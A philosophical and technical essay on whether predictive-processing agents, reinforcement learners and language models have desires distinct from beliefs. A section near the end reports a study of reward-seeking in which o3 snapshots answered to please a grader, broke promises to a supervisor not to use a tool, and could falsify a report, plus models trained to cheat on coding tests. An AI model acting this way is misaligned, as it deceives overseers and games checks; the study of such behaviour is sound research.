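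A defender of predictions could answer that these people make two predictions, "I will take the drug" and "I won't enjoy it". Yon and colleagues themselves describe the compulsion as an expectation about one's future actions. The clinical cases are therefore good evidence for two mechanisms, but weaker evidence that one of them isn't predictive. The defender still has to explain why the first prediction leads to action, when the same person can predict a relapse with dread and take steps to prevent it. Krupnik instead concludes that people with such disorders do desire their symptoms, despite the suffering. That makes the desire independent of any belief that acting on it will help, which is close to what Yon and colleagues wanted to show.

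The claim that agents must track probability and value separately holds for flexible choice, but not for every kind of choice. A model-free rat stores one number for each action. It gives the same value of 1 to an arm that always has food worth 1 and to an arm that has food worth 2 half the time. The rat can choose well between actions with these numbers, although it can't tell a likely outcome from a valuable one. But it chooses worse when something changes, as the devaluation test showed.

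### A preference that outlasts the evidence

Active inference has included two such records since it introduced prior preferences. Smith, Ramstead and Kiefer (2022) argue in *Active inference models do not contradict folk psychology* that models of motor control can do without desires, but models of decisions need them. The decision models have no term labelled "desire", but they have terms for what an agent desires and how strongly.

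Smith and colleagues simulated an agent that left a dark room for different reasons. In everyday psychology, we might say in each case that the agent wanted to leave. The formula for expected free energy can give a finer description because it separates a drive for information from a drive for reward. Suppose one agent goes out to discover what is there and another goes out to eat. If we told both beforehand exactly what was outside, only the hungry agent would still have a reason to go.

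According to Krupnik, a precision parameter represents the strength of desire in these simulations. If this parameter multiplies the whole score, as in the formula for choosing policies (here, sequences of actions), raising it strengthens both curiosity and hunger. Sharpening the preference distribution strengthens only hunger, so it is a better match for wanting food more.

Junker and colleagues agree that active inference can include desires, but only in its later form. In the earlier form, a stubborn prediction is both forecast and goal, so there is no separate state that could be the desire. In the later form, the agent uses its preferences, in table C, as the benchmark for choosing a policy, and learning about the world changes only tables A and B. Junker and colleagues conclude that these preferences work just as desires do in the Humean theory.

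They illustrate this with an agent that prefers to see red and explores a world that turns out to be blue. Suppose the agent's preferences assign a probability of 0.9 to red and 0.1 to blue. It begins with no idea which colour is more common, so it counts one imaginary sighting of each. After 98 real sightings, all blue, it expects blue next time with a probability of 99/100, but its preference for red is still 0.9.

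The preference still affects what the agent does. Suppose a door opens onto an unexplored area where the agent thinks red and blue are equally likely. Under its preferences, the expected surprisal is 2.28 if it stays and 1.20 if it goes through the door, so it goes through even if we leave out the value of the information.

An agent with only one number for red can't believe that its world is blue and still prefer red. If its prediction of 0.9 rests on nine red sightings out of ten and it learns in the ordinary way, the 98 blue sightings bring the prediction down to 9/108, or about 0.08, and it stops looking for red. If the prediction can't change, the agent goes on expecting red in a blue world.

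Separating preferences from predictions also allows for conflict. Junker and colleagues describe a dieter who can foresee that a slice of cake would satisfy a preference for rich food, but who picks the healthier option because the policy of dieting has high precision. A dieter with only stubborn predictions would have to keep predicting that they won't eat the cake.

Junker and colleagues are less convincing when they argue from ties between options. A donkey halfway between two equally good bales of hay has no stronger prediction to act on, and they think it may need a separate intention to move. They reject random noise as a tiebreaker because the options would then no longer be equal. But an agent can choose at random between two policies with equal scores without making either bale better.

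Some supporters of active inference would still call the preference for red a belief. A 2022 textbook by Parr, Pezzulo and Friston describes preferences as beliefs about what the agent will do and encounter, and says this "replaces the notion of value with the notion of (prior) belief". Junker and colleagues answer that "belief" in this literature means any probability distribution over a set of states. Whether a distribution has the direction of fit of an ordinary belief depends on how the agent uses it. This seems right for the agent in the blue world. Its 0.9 for red would be a terrible forecast, but the agent never uses it as one.

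Every agent in the theory minimises free energy, but this also doesn't help settle whether preferred predictions are desires. Bruineberg, Rietveld and colleagues (2018) show in *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* that an agent without preferences reaches the minimum when its beliefs fit the world, whereas for an agent with preferences the minimum also depends on getting the observations it prefers.

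The blue world example is less demanding than it looks, however, because the modeller decides in advance that seeing blue won't change C. Junker and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have written much less about how an agent should update C than about how it should update A and B. A model whose preferences never change can't explain how people come to want new things.

### The contaminated water

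*A Humean challenge to predictive coding* (Klein, 2021) develops the earlier example of people who stop drinking when they learn that their water is unsafe. It uses the philosopher David Lewis's idea that "any values can go with any credences". In Junker and colleagues' version, the theory has to explain both action and learning, and each requires something different of the same prediction.

The prediction "when I am thirsty, I drink water" can produce action only if it is hard to revise, but the agent has to give it up when it hears that the water is contaminated.

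An agent that learned from evidence in the ordinary way would hardly respond to the warning about contaminated water, and it would lose interest in water when it needed water most. Suppose that it drank on 99 of the last 100 occasions when it was thirsty. If it treats the warning as one more occasion, this time without a drink, its prediction that it will drink falls only from 0.99 to 99/101, or about 0.98. A hundred thirsty hours in a desert without a drink lower it to 99/200, or about 0.5. Adding an exception for contamination would bring back the earlier problem of endless exceptions. On the Humean theory, the agent can leave its other beliefs alone and change what it wants, for instance by coming to prefer bottled drinks to tap water.

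An agent with separate preferences has an even simpler solution, because it doesn't need to change its basic preferences either. Suppose it gives a preferred probability of 0.6 to being refreshed, 0.3 to staying thirsty and 0.1 to being sick, and that clean water is sure to refresh it.

| Option | Forecast | Expected surprisal under the preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Drink clean water | Refreshed | 0.51 |
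| Don't drink | Thirsty | 1.20 |
| Drink contaminated water | Sick 90% of the time, otherwise refreshed | 2.12 |

When the agent hears the warning, it moves from the first row to the second, and only its forecast has changed. A Humean can describe this the same way. The agent wanted that water as a means to being refreshed, and a new belief about the means was enough to remove that desire. So the contaminated water is a serious problem for stubborn predictions, but it doesn't show that preferences must be able to change through learning. Better examples are people who acquire a taste for olives, or who grow tired of a dish they used to love.

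### Preferring whatever happens

Sajid, Ball and colleagues (2019) gave their agents a way to learn preferences in *Active inference*, a comparison of the theory with reinforcement learning. The agent keeps a count $c_o$ for each kind of outcome and turns the counts into a preference distribution:

$$C(o) = \frac{c_o}{\sum_{o'} c_{o'}}$$

Each time an agent observes an outcome, it adds to that outcome's count, which is the usual Bayesian way to learn how common each outcome is. *Exploration and preference satisfaction trade-off in reward-free learning* (2021) uses the same rule with a learning rate, which sets how much each observation adds.

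Sajid and colleagues tested their agents on a simulated frozen lake of three by three squares, with a Frisbee on one square and a hole in another. The agents began with no preference between the outcomes. Some agents came across the hole first and couldn't get out, so they kept observing the same outcome until the episode ended.

A simplified version shows how quickly this takes effect. (The agents in the paper learned a separate preference for each time step.) The three outcomes (safe ice, hole and Frisbee) each start with a count of 1. In a 15-step episode, the agent spends three steps on the ice and then 12 in the hole. The counts are now 4, 13 and 1, so after a single accident the agent gives the hole a preferred probability of 0.72 and the Frisbee 0.06.

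In the simulations, agents that had fallen into the hole began to seek it out, and agents that had come across the Frisbee did the same with the Frisbee. When the agents also had to learn about the lake, they explored it at first, but after five trials they went straight to the hole. Sajid and colleagues imagine such an agent concluding "I am the sort of creature that enjoys spending time in holes".

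They defend this result. They accept that it would be a failure if a designer wanted the Frisbee, but argue that active inference requires only that an agent keep up a consistent way of life over time, which the hole-seekers do. They also suggest that the outcomes an agent can achieve are ones that support its survival. This makes some sense, because an animal can only count states it has lived through. But it can live through much that is bad for it, and an animal that had been hungry for most of its life would learn to prefer hunger.

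Junker and colleagues find the rule implausible as an account of human tastes. They imagine an agent in an Italian village with one restaurant, where it orders at random and keeps a tally of what it eats. By chance, it has spaghetti slightly more often than anything else. The tally then makes it more likely to order spaghetti, which increases spaghetti's lead, until the agent eats spaghetti every night and decides that this is its favourite food. How the spaghetti tastes plays no part in this process, whereas people can often tell whether they like a food from one bite and don't need repeated exposure to dislike pain.

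The larger problem is explaining how wants change without giving up the theory's economy, and Junker and colleagues doubt that this can be done. If preferences are learned from the same evidence as beliefs and by the same rule, the agent tends to want whatever it has come to expect. Giving preferences their own rule lets the agent want one thing and expect another, but the theory then no longer explains the mind by a single process of Bayesian belief updating.

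The agent in the blue world illustrates the first case. Suppose its preference of 0.9 for red comes from counts of 9 for red and 1 for blue, and it adds each patch it sees to these counts. After nine blue patches, it prefers blue. With a learning rate of 0.01, the change takes just over 800 patches, so slower learning only delays it.

Junker and colleagues may overstate how far belief and goal would merge. A table of likelihoods gives the probability of an outcome in a particular place, while the learned preference is a single tally over all places. On a patch of safe ice, an agent that prefers holes still expects to see ice, so its belief and goal differ. But it can't go on preferring something it seldom gets. This is a loss, since people often want things because they have never had them.

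Preferences can have their own rule without being mysterious. *Two Routes to Interoceptive Prioritisation* (Grimbly, Kuske and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated forager with several bodily needs. The forager estimates how thirsty it is and raises its preference for water accordingly. If thirst becomes critical, it heavily penalises everything else on the map. A fixed formula changes the preference based on the forager's belief about its body, rather than on a count of how often it has found water.

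Animals seem able to do something similar. *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment* describes rats that had seen a stick pop out together with a spray of salt water. Experimenters then injected them with chemicals that made them feel severely deprived of salt. When the stick next appeared, without any spray, the rats went straight to it and gnawed it. They can't have learned this by counting, because their behavior changed almost immediately after the injection.

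A theorist who favors fixed preferences could say that the rats had always preferred a normal level of salt in the body, and that the injection changed only their estimate of that level. The same kind of explanation accounted for the contaminated water. It requires the rats to know that salt water would correct the shortage. If they don't know this, the shortage must make the salt attractive more directly, as in Grimbly and colleagues' formula.

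Neither answer explains where the formula or the fixed preferences come from. Reinforcement learning has the same gap, because it takes the reward function as given. Junker and colleagues think active inference could borrow a theory of value learning from elsewhere, and that the only obstacle is the ambition to explain the whole mind with prior beliefs and Bayesian updating.

### Exchanging beliefs for desires

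A third position is that the division of an agent's states into beliefs and desires is partly a choice of description. Both sides so far have assumed that it is a fact about the agent. Rosas and colleagues give the mathematics behind the third position, starting from the expected return, which is a sum of probabilities times returns. Since the order of multiplication makes no difference, the probabilities and the returns can change places.

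Suppose an agent gives one outcome a probability of 0.4 and a return of 3, and another a probability of 0.6 and a return of 1. The expected return is 0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × 1 = 1.8. If we divide the returns by their sum, 4, and multiply the probabilities by 4, the returns become 0.75 and 0.25 and the probabilities become 1.6 and 2.4. The total is still 0.75 × 1.6 + 0.25 × 2.4 = 1.8, but the old returns could now be read as probabilities and the old probabilities as returns.

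A complete swap like this produces an odd agent. Its probabilities would stay the same whatever it did, and its returns would change with every plan. But one can also mix the two lists by degrees. Take a positive weight $g(u)$ that depends on the utility $u$ of an outcome. Multiply each probability by the weight, rescale so that the probabilities sum to 1, and divide each utility by the same weight:

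$$p_i' = \frac{g(u_i)\,p_i}{\sum_j g(u_j)\,p_j}, \qquad u_i' = \frac{u_i}{g(u_i)}$$

With a weight such as $1 + u$, this is a *Jeffrey-Bolker rotation*, named after the philosopher Richard Jeffrey and the mathematician Ethan Bolker. Suppose an agent can choose between a sure outcome worth 1 and a gamble with a 40% chance of an outcome worth 3 and a 60% chance of nothing. The weights are 2 for the sure outcome, 4 for winning and 1 for losing. The new probability of winning is 0.4 × 4 / (0.4 × 4 + 0.6 × 1) = 0.73, and the new utility of winning is 3/4.

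| Option | Original description | Expected utility | Rotated description | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | A sure 1 | 1 | A sure 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Gamble | A 40% chance of 3 | 1.2 | A 73% chance of 0.75 | 0.545 |

The agent prefers the gamble under both descriptions. This isn't a coincidence of the numbers. When we multiply the new probabilities by the new utilities, the weights cancel, and an option with an old expected utility of $U$ has a new one of

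$$U' = \frac{U}{1 + U}$$

This rises whenever $U$ rises, so the ranking of options stays the same as long as $1 + u$ is positive for every outcome.

Two observers could therefore watch the agent for years and disagree about what it believes and wants. One might conclude that it gives the gamble a 40% chance and values the prize three times as much as the sure outcome. The other might conclude that it gives the gamble a 73% chance and values the prize only one and a half times as much. None of its choices would prove either observer wrong. If its choices were our only evidence, we could use either description.

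The freedom has limits, since a weight of $e^u$ gives the sure outcome a value of 0.37 and the gamble 0.14, which reverses the preference. The luck problem in planning as inference arose similarly, because conditioning on success reweights the probabilities without changing the rewards to match.

The two descriptions also differ in ways that don't show up in choices. Suppose the prize rises from 3 to 9. In the original description, the chance of winning stays at 40%. In the rotated one, it rises from 73% to 87%, so the agent's estimate of its chances depends on the size of the prize. If the agent consults a record of past draws, 40% of them wins, whatever the prize, then only the original description fits its inner workings. An observer could also ask the agent for a forecast and compare it with the results.

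Preferring the original description for this reason assumes that beliefs ought to match how often things happen, which is the direction of fit that philosophers ascribe to belief. The rotation doesn't undermine that idea, but it shows that we can't tell from choices alone which of an agent's states ought to match those frequencies. In the blue world, we could tell the belief from the preference because we could see which table the sightings changed.

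Grimbly and colleagues designed a forager that shows how hard this can be without access to the tables. It lives on a six-by-six grid and must manage hunger, thirst and oxygen, and it can't breathe while it drinks. They tested two changes to help it deal with urgent needs. One made its signal about the most urgent need more reliable, which improved its beliefs. The other strengthened its preference for food or water. Both changes lengthened its survival on average over 72 layouts of the grid, so an observer couldn't tell from longer survival alone which change they had made.

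The two changes did have different effects inside the agent. More reliable signals made it more certain about the state of its body. Stronger preferences kept its most endangered need further from the fatal limit. In an earlier set of 11 layouts, stronger preferences also led the agent to visit, and so learn about, a narrower range of bodily states. But each change also affected some of the measures associated with the other. Grimbly and colleagues likewise conclude that a model can reproduce an animal's behaviour without using the animal's mechanism. To find out whether a thirsty animal had clearer information or a stronger desire, an experimenter would have to measure its uncertainty as well as how long it survived.

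## Which machines would count as wanting something?

An engineer can open a machine and look for its preferences, which is harder to do with an animal. The agent in the blue world stored its preference separately from its beliefs, compared it with predicted consequences, and kept it even when the evidence contradicted it. Other machines have only some of these features.

| Machine | Preference stored apart from beliefs | Compared with predicted consequences | Kept against the evidence |
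|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | No | No | No |
| Thermostat | Yes | No | Yes |
| Learner with cached values | No | No | No |
| Expected-free-energy planner | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless it learns its preferences |
| Sequence model prompted with a high return | Only in the prompt | Not by design | As long as the prompt lasts |
| Language model tuned with reward | Unclear | Sometimes, it seems | Unclear |

"Wanting" here means having a state that does the work of a desire. A machine could have such a state without feeling anything.

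### Reading beliefs into a rock

A rock on a beach warms up when the sun comes out, so someone could call its temperature an estimate of how sunny it is. *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners* (Virgo, Biehl and McGregor, 2021) works out when such an interpretation is consistent. An interpretation there assigns a belief to each physical state of the machine and includes a model of how the hidden world produces the machine's inputs. To be consistent, whenever an input changes the machine's state, the belief assigned to the new state must be the one that Bayes' rule gives.

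Every machine passes this test if the model is trivial. We can attach the same belief to all of the rock's temperatures, that the world is in its only possible state, and no input will ever contradict it. A more interesting interpretation restricts how the machine can behave. If a machine with finitely many states could move from any state to any other after any input, only trivial interpretations would fit.

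Several interesting interpretations can fit the same machine. Virgo and colleagues give the example of a machine that counts two kinds of observation, which we can call heads and tails. Suppose it has counted seven heads and five tails. On one reading, it is estimating the unknown bias of a coin. If it started with no preference among the possible biases, it now expects heads next with probability 8/14, or 0.57. On another reading, it is working out whether a coin lands heads 60% of the time or 40% of the time. If it started with the two equally likely, the odds are now 1.5² = 2.25 to 1 in favor of 60%, so the machine is 69% sure of it. Both readings fit every change in the counters. Virgo and colleagues conclude that the correct reading can't be determined from a machine's dynamics, though they leave open that it might be determined by a designer's intention or a history of natural selection.

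Wanting also requires some way of acting. *Path integrals, particular kinds, and strange things* (2022), a paper on the physics behind the free energy principle, separates systems that can influence their surroundings from inert ones that can't. The paper rules out panpsychism, the view that everything has a mind, because nobody could observe whether the inside of an inert system was inferring anything. A warm rock isn't perfectly inert, because it heats the sand beneath it. But it would lose its heat in the same way whatever happened to the sand, and no part of it favours one result over another.

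### A goal that isn't in the machine

*Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (Biehl and Virgo, 2022) extends this approach to goals. A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) is a decision problem with hidden states, observations, actions and rewards. A machine counts as solving one if its states carry beliefs that follow Bayes' rule and its output is always the best action given those beliefs. Biehl and Virgo propose calling the machine and the problem, taken together, an agent.

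The philosopher Daniel Dennett held that we should treat a system as having beliefs and desires when doing so improves our predictions. Biehl and Virgo drew on this idea, but they check the interpretation against the machine's internal workings. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) interprets only outward behaviour.

Biehl and Virgo's example is a machine that stores one number between 0 and 1. It produces output 1 if the number is below 0.1188 and output 2 otherwise. A fixed formula updates the number after each input. For instance, if the number is 0.5, input 1 changes it to 0.648.

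The reason for this arithmetic becomes clear when we add a decision problem that Edward Sondik published in 1978. The problem has two hidden states, and a different action is better in each. If the machine's number is its probability for the first state, Bayes' rule gives the update from 0.5 to 0.648. The state may change before the input arrives, which lowers the probability to 0.45. Input 1 has a probability of 0.9 in the first state and 0.4 in the second, so the new probability is 0.45 × 0.9 / (0.45 × 0.9 + 0.55 × 0.4) = 0.648. The best action changes at the threshold of 0.1188.

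The machine therefore behaves like an ideal agent with a goal, but the goal isn't anywhere inside it. It contains only the best action for each belief, which somebody worked out beforehand. If the payoffs changed, it would keep acting the same way. If they all became ten times larger, its actions would still be optimal, so we couldn't work out the size of the payoffs by taking the machine apart. In Biehl and Virgo's account, the hidden states and rewards are part of the interpretation and need no physical counterpart, and the machine never observes a reward.

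The definition is also too broad to pick out machines with desires. It allows a problem in which every action earns the same reward. If ties count as optimal, any machine solves that problem whatever it does, so a consistent interpretation isn't enough to show that a machine wants something.

In *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle*, Seth, Korbak and Tschantz (2022) draw a related distinction between being a model and having one. Their example is the Watt governor, a device with spinning weights that regulates the speed of a steam engine. An outside observer can describe the governor as performing inference, but it has no model that it uses to do this. Seth and colleagues think we are justified in saying that a system has a model when doing so leads to new, testable predictions, and they regard the difference between being and having a model as one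 of degree.

### Thermostats and stored values

A thermostat stores its setting separately, so a week of cold weather doesn't lower the setting. But the thermostat doesn't forecast what the heating will do. If someone rewired the heating switch to turn on the air conditioning, the thermostat would respond to the cold by making the house colder, and would keep doing so indefinitely. A planner that learned the switch's new effect would leave it off. This is the kind of testable difference that Seth and colleagues ask for, and it counts against saying that the thermostat has a model.

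A learner with cached values, by contrast, does adapt. After enough cold nights, it would stop using a switch for which it had stored a high value. But like the model-free rat's, its stored values combine how likely an outcome is with how good it is, and it doesn't predict a temperature that it could compare with a target. The standard of success may also lie outside the machine. If a trainer's program computes the reward, the finished learner retains only the reward's effects on its stored values.

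*Active Inference and Intentional Behaviour* (Friston, Salvatori and colleagues, 2023) puts both machines in the lowest of three grades. *Reactive* behaviour covers reflexes, set points and looking up the best action in a table. *Sentient* behaviour requires the agent to plan using the predicted sensory consequences of its actions. *Intentional* behaviour requires it to plan towards a particular end state, which may be many steps away. Friston and colleagues suggest that insects might reach the middle grade and mammals the highest. They define the grades by the structure of the agent's model and leave open whether that structure bears on felt experience.

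### Planning backward from an end

The expected-free-energy planner belongs in the middle grade because it scores each policy (here, a combination of controllable transitions) by its predicted observations. Even with access to the planner's tables, we can misjudge its goal. Friston and colleagues simulated a 2022 experiment in which neurons grown in a dish learned to move the paddle in the video game Pong. The simulated agent received random input whenever it missed the ball. It learned which hidden states led to unpredictable observations and avoided those states because of their high ambiguity. It managed rallies of up to seven hits on a five-by-six grid. Nobody had given it a preference for hitting the ball, and it was avoiding the random input that followed a miss, but a spectator would say that it wanted to hit the ball.

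On a wider, shallower grid, the agent had to start moving earlier, and its rallies never exceeded four hits. Friston and colleagues then set the states in which the paddle meets the ball as its intended states. After about three minutes of simulated time, it played fluently.

The added method, *inductive planning*, works backward from the intended state. Suppose an agent in room A wants to reach room G. A has doors to B and C, B leads on to D, and D leads to G, while C has no other exit. The agent first marks the rooms from which it could reach G in one move, which adds D. It then marks the rooms from which it could reach those, which adds B, and on the third round it reaches its own room, A. It now knows that it is three moves away and that its next room must be one it had marked by the second round. C isn't among them, so the agent adds a large penalty $H$ to any policy that leads there:

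$$P(u) \propto e^{-G(u) - H(u)}$$

Here $u$ is the policy and $G(u)$ its expected free energy. If B and C are otherwise equal, a penalty of 6.9 on C makes it about a thousand times less probable than B. The agent needs to look only one step ahead, because the marking has already ruled out the dead ends.

Friston and colleagues compared agents with and without this method on 100 versions of the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves coloured balls between pillars to match a target arrangement. Both agents looked one move ahead and had 12 moves per puzzle. The agent with only preferred observations solved none of the puzzles that needed five or more moves. The agent with an intended arrangement solved all 100.

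This is a large gain in ability, but it is less clearly a new kind of wanting. The weaker agent also had a target, kept it, and chose the moves that would bring it closest. It failed because some solutions require moving away from the target first. The grade also depends heavily on knowledge, because an agent must know precisely which states lead to which. Friston and colleagues accept that a baby can't act intentionally by their definition, though babies seem to want things at least as much as warehouse robots do. A warehouse robot could meet the definition if it had an accurate map and worked out its route backward from the loading bay.

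Friston and colleagues also claim that reinforcement learning can't explain either of the higher grades. That is true of the lookup tables they use as their example. But they also describe model-based learners, which simulate the consequences of possible actions before choosing one. If such a learner stores its reward function separately from its world model, it has the same features as the expected-free-energy planner.

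### A model that plays to lose

A sequence model can learn to act from records of past runs. Each record lists the observations, actions and total return, and the model learns to continue such records. To get good performance, a user starts a new record with a high return and lets the model fill in the actions.

Suppose that in records of a maze, 90% of the runs that ended with food began with a left turn, and 80% of the runs that ended without food began with a right turn. A model trained on these records turns left 90% of the time if the user asks for food, and right 80% of the time if the user asks for no food. It acts on either request, so it would be odd to say that it wants food.

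The requested return works a little like a preference, because it is separate from what the model has learned about mazes and stays in the prompt even when a run goes badly. But the model is built to estimate which turn usually accompanies that return, which leaves it open to the luck problem. It isn't built to forecast the result of each turn and compare it with the request. A large network might learn to make that comparison internally, but we would have to look inside it to find out. If it hasn't, any goal belongs to the model and the prompt together.

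### Reward tuning as Bayesian inference

Developers often train a language model first to predict text and then to produce answers that score well under a reward function. In the second stage, they usually add a penalty for moving too far from the original model. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, analyse this objective:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r(x)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

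Here $\pi_0$ gives the original model's probability for each answer $x$, $\pi$ gives the tuned model's, $r$ is the reward, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The best possible tuned model is

$$\pi^*(x) = \frac{\pi_0(x)\, e^{r(x)/\beta}}{Z}$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. To see why, solve this equation for the reward, which gives $r = \beta \ln(\pi^*/\pi_0) + \beta \ln Z$, and substitute it into the objective:

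$$J(\pi) = \beta \ln Z - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

The first term is fixed and the divergence is never negative, so the objective is highest when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$. $\pi^*$ has the form of a posterior under Bayes' rule, with the original model as the prior and the exponential of the reward as the likelihood. It is also the solution to KL control, with the original model in place of the free dynamics. The luck problem doesn't arise if the reward depends only on the text, because the model produces every word itself.

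Suppose the original model gives one answer with probability 0.8 and another with probability 0.2, the rewards are 0 and 2, and $\beta$ is 1. The weights are 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 and 0.2 × $e^2$ = 1.478, so the probability of the second answer rises from 0.2 to 1.478/2.278 = 0.65. The objective is 0.82, compared with 0.40 if the model didn't change and 0.39 if it always gave the second answer, because the penalty would cancel the extra reward. Without a penalty, always giving the second answer would be best. Korbak and colleagues call this *distribution collapse* and link it to the repetitive text that such training can produce.

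Real training only approximates this optimum. Korbak and colleagues note that the network may be unable to represent the exact posterior, whatever its weights, and that their account doesn't explain some regularities in how reward grows during tuning. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) notes that developers can also limit how much tuning changes the network by stopping early, but expresses doubt that the result holds for that method.

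Even if the model matched the formula perfectly, we still wouldn't know whether it pursues anything. The figure of 0.65 combines the original odds with the reward, and we can't separate the two afterwards. A model that started at even odds and had rewards of 0 and 0.61 would end up with the same probabilities. The formula also doesn't specify how the model arrives at them. A model could give the second answer 65% of the time because it has picked up a habit of phrasing, or because it works out what would score well and writes that.

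### What happens when the grader's wishes change

In one test, a user asked a version of OpenAI's o3 for a random odd number. A stray block of text in the prompt mentioned a grader (an automated process that scores a model's outputs) that rewarded even numbers, and the model answered 4. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) gives this as an example of *reward-seeking*, or acting on beliefs about what the grader rewards.

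A single example like this is weak evidence, and ordinary behaviour usually doesn't reveal the model's motive. When the grader rewards what the developers intend, a model that tries to please the grader acts just like one that tries to do what the developers want. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, describes how researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI told these two motives apart by changing the model's beliefs.

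Researchers trained two copies of the same model on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership demanded honesty. In the other copy's documents, these preferences were swapped. The documents described what each party wanted but never how a model behaved, so the copies had no behaviour to imitate. The parties' preferences had to conflict because, in earlier trials with only one party, models tended to infer that everyone else wanted the same thing.

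Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needed for a coding task. The table shows how often it broke the promise, for an early and a late snapshot from o3's reinforcement learning. Neither snapshot had received safety training.

| Snapshot | Believes the grader rewards completion | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
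| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

A second test, in which the model could falsify a regulatory report, showed a similar pattern. Højmark and colleagues also tested neutral choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 sets of tasks, the grader's influence relative to users and developers grew during training. The other parties' influence relative to each other changed less, so the model late in training hadn't simply become more responsive to authority in general.

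To check the method, the researchers applied it to models trained to please a known party. It usually identified the right party, although the model trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader in three of four sets of tasks. They also tested two models that Redwood Research had trained in a way that led them to cheat on coding tests. On one choice of style, the first model's average shift towards the grader's preference was 33 percentage points before that training and 86 after it. The second model's rose from 2 points to 15.

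The late snapshot behaved much like the thirsty agent that heard its water was contaminated. In both cases a new belief about the means changed the action, which makes sense if the aim stayed the same. The snapshot may also have compared its options by their predicted results. In one transcript, it considered admitting that it couldn't finish, reasoned that the tests would then fail and the grader would mark it down, and broke its promise. The researchers chose that transcript as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often this happens. A simpler rule of doing whatever the grader is said to reward could produce much of the same behaviour.

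The experiment also doesn't show whether the model values approval for its own sake or seeks it to protect something else, for instance by avoiding modification. Højmark and colleagues deliberately count both as reward-seeking. They didn't test whether the model would keep seeking approval after learning that no grader was present. Their evidence that reward-seeking grew during training comes from a single run, mostly on short coding tasks, and the invented documents may have changed more than the intended beliefs. Still, the study is a better reason than the training formula to credit a language model with something like a want.

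### Whose preferences are they?

Some researchers would say that none of these machines want anything, even those that pass every test, because designers specified their preferences. The enactive school in cognitive science, which ties the mind to the way living things maintain themselves, has developed this objection furthest.

Kiverstein, Kirchhoff and Froese (2022), in *The Problem of Meaning*, ask what it would take for an artificial agent to be the source of its own values. They begin with two properties of living things, *autonomy* and *adaptivity*. A system is autonomous if its processes depend on one another and must keep rebuilding the system to stop it from falling apart. It is adaptive if it can steer away from situations that threaten its autonomy. A bacterium that swims towards food has both properties, and food is good for it whether or not anyone is watching, whereas a simulated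 planner is unaffected if it never finds its food.

In *Active Inference and the Primacy of the 'I Can'*, Bruineberg gives the example of someone standing under a scalding shower. If the brain only had to represent the world accurately, it could settle for "this shower is too hot". Bruineberg compares it instead to a crooked scientist who is determined to prove the theory "I am alive" and changes the world to keep it true. He bases preferences on what an animal needs to survive and flourish. He considers the neuroscientist Anil Seth's account too narrow, because it explains purpose only where the body has to keep essential variables such as temperature within limits.

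The objection that a machine's preferences aren't its own because its designers chose them is weak on its own. People don't choose to feel thirst either. Evolution gave them that preference, but it is still theirs. Whether anything is at stake for the machine matters more.

If self-maintenance is required for wanting, and it only means staying in operation, the condition is too easy to meet. A robot vacuum cleaner stops working if it fails to reach its charger, yet it doesn't seem any more capable of wanting than one that runs off a cable. Enactivists can answer that the vacuum cleaner doesn't rebuild itself. But people can also want things without maintaining themselves. A patient whose body depends entirely on machines can still want to see their family, and a hunger striker risks death for something they want.

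Kiverstein and colleagues don't restrict values to metabolism either. They suggest that a robot could acquire self-sustaining patterns of sensing and acting that could ground its values. The robot's designer wouldn't have written these patterns in, but they still might not amount to wants. The simulated agent that kept going to devalued food also had a self-sustaining pattern, even though it preferred something else.

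A functionalist holds that a state is a desire because of what it does, regardless of what it is made of or who put it there. In *The Physics of 'As If'*, Friston argues that the mathematics supports a functionalist reading of the brain. At a suitable scale, he writes, we can describe neuronal activity exactly as inference, just as an astronomer can treat the moon as a sphere when calculating its path. But by this standard we could also credit pendulums with beliefs, because we can model two coupled pendulums as inferring each other's states, as Kiverstein and colleagues point out.

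Beyond a matching description, functionalists can require that a machine have separate parts for beliefs and preferences, so that changing only the preference leads to new and suitable plans. The expected-free-energy planner passes this test. The machine that solves Sondik's problem fails it because it has no preference to change, even though a planner with the same beliefs and payoffs would act in exactly the same way.

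On this view, the planner can want food even if it is no worse off without it. The enactive authors are right that nothing is at stake for the planner, but that is a reason to doubt that its wants matter, and only indirectly a reason to doubt that it has them. They have a stronger case for doubting that what it wants is food. In a simulated maze, "food" is a programmer's label for one row of a table, and the program would run identically if the label were "shock". A robot with a battery gauge and a real charger more plausibly wants electricity, because the way the robot works ties the state it prefers to electricity.

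## Do these accounts explain behaviour or redescribe it?

A theorist who models a real animal decides which preferences the model contains, much as a programmer decides how to label a simulated agent's outcomes. Critics charge that this freedom leaves the theory explaining nothing:

1. For any behaviour, a theorist can choose preferences that make it optimal.
2. A description that fits every behaviour rules none out.
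3. So calling a goal a preferred prediction explains nothing by itself.

Suppose a rat always turns left, wherever the food is. A theorist can model this by assigning a preferred probability of 0.99 to the feel of a left turn and 0.01 to the feel of a right turn. The expected surprisal is 0.01 for left and 4.61 for right, so the model turns left 99% of the time. If the rat had alternated between left and right, the theorist could have said it prefers a turn that differs from the last one. The model fits in both cases only because the theorist chose the preferences after watching the rat.

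### What the complete class theorem allows

Proponents of active inference often support the first premise with the *complete class theorem*, which goes back to the statistician Abraham Wald's work in the 1940s. The theorem concerns rules for making decisions when the state of the world is uncertain. A rule is *admissible* if no other rule does at least as well in every state and better in at least one. When there are finitely many states, every admissible rule is the best rule for an agent with some prior belief about which state it is in.

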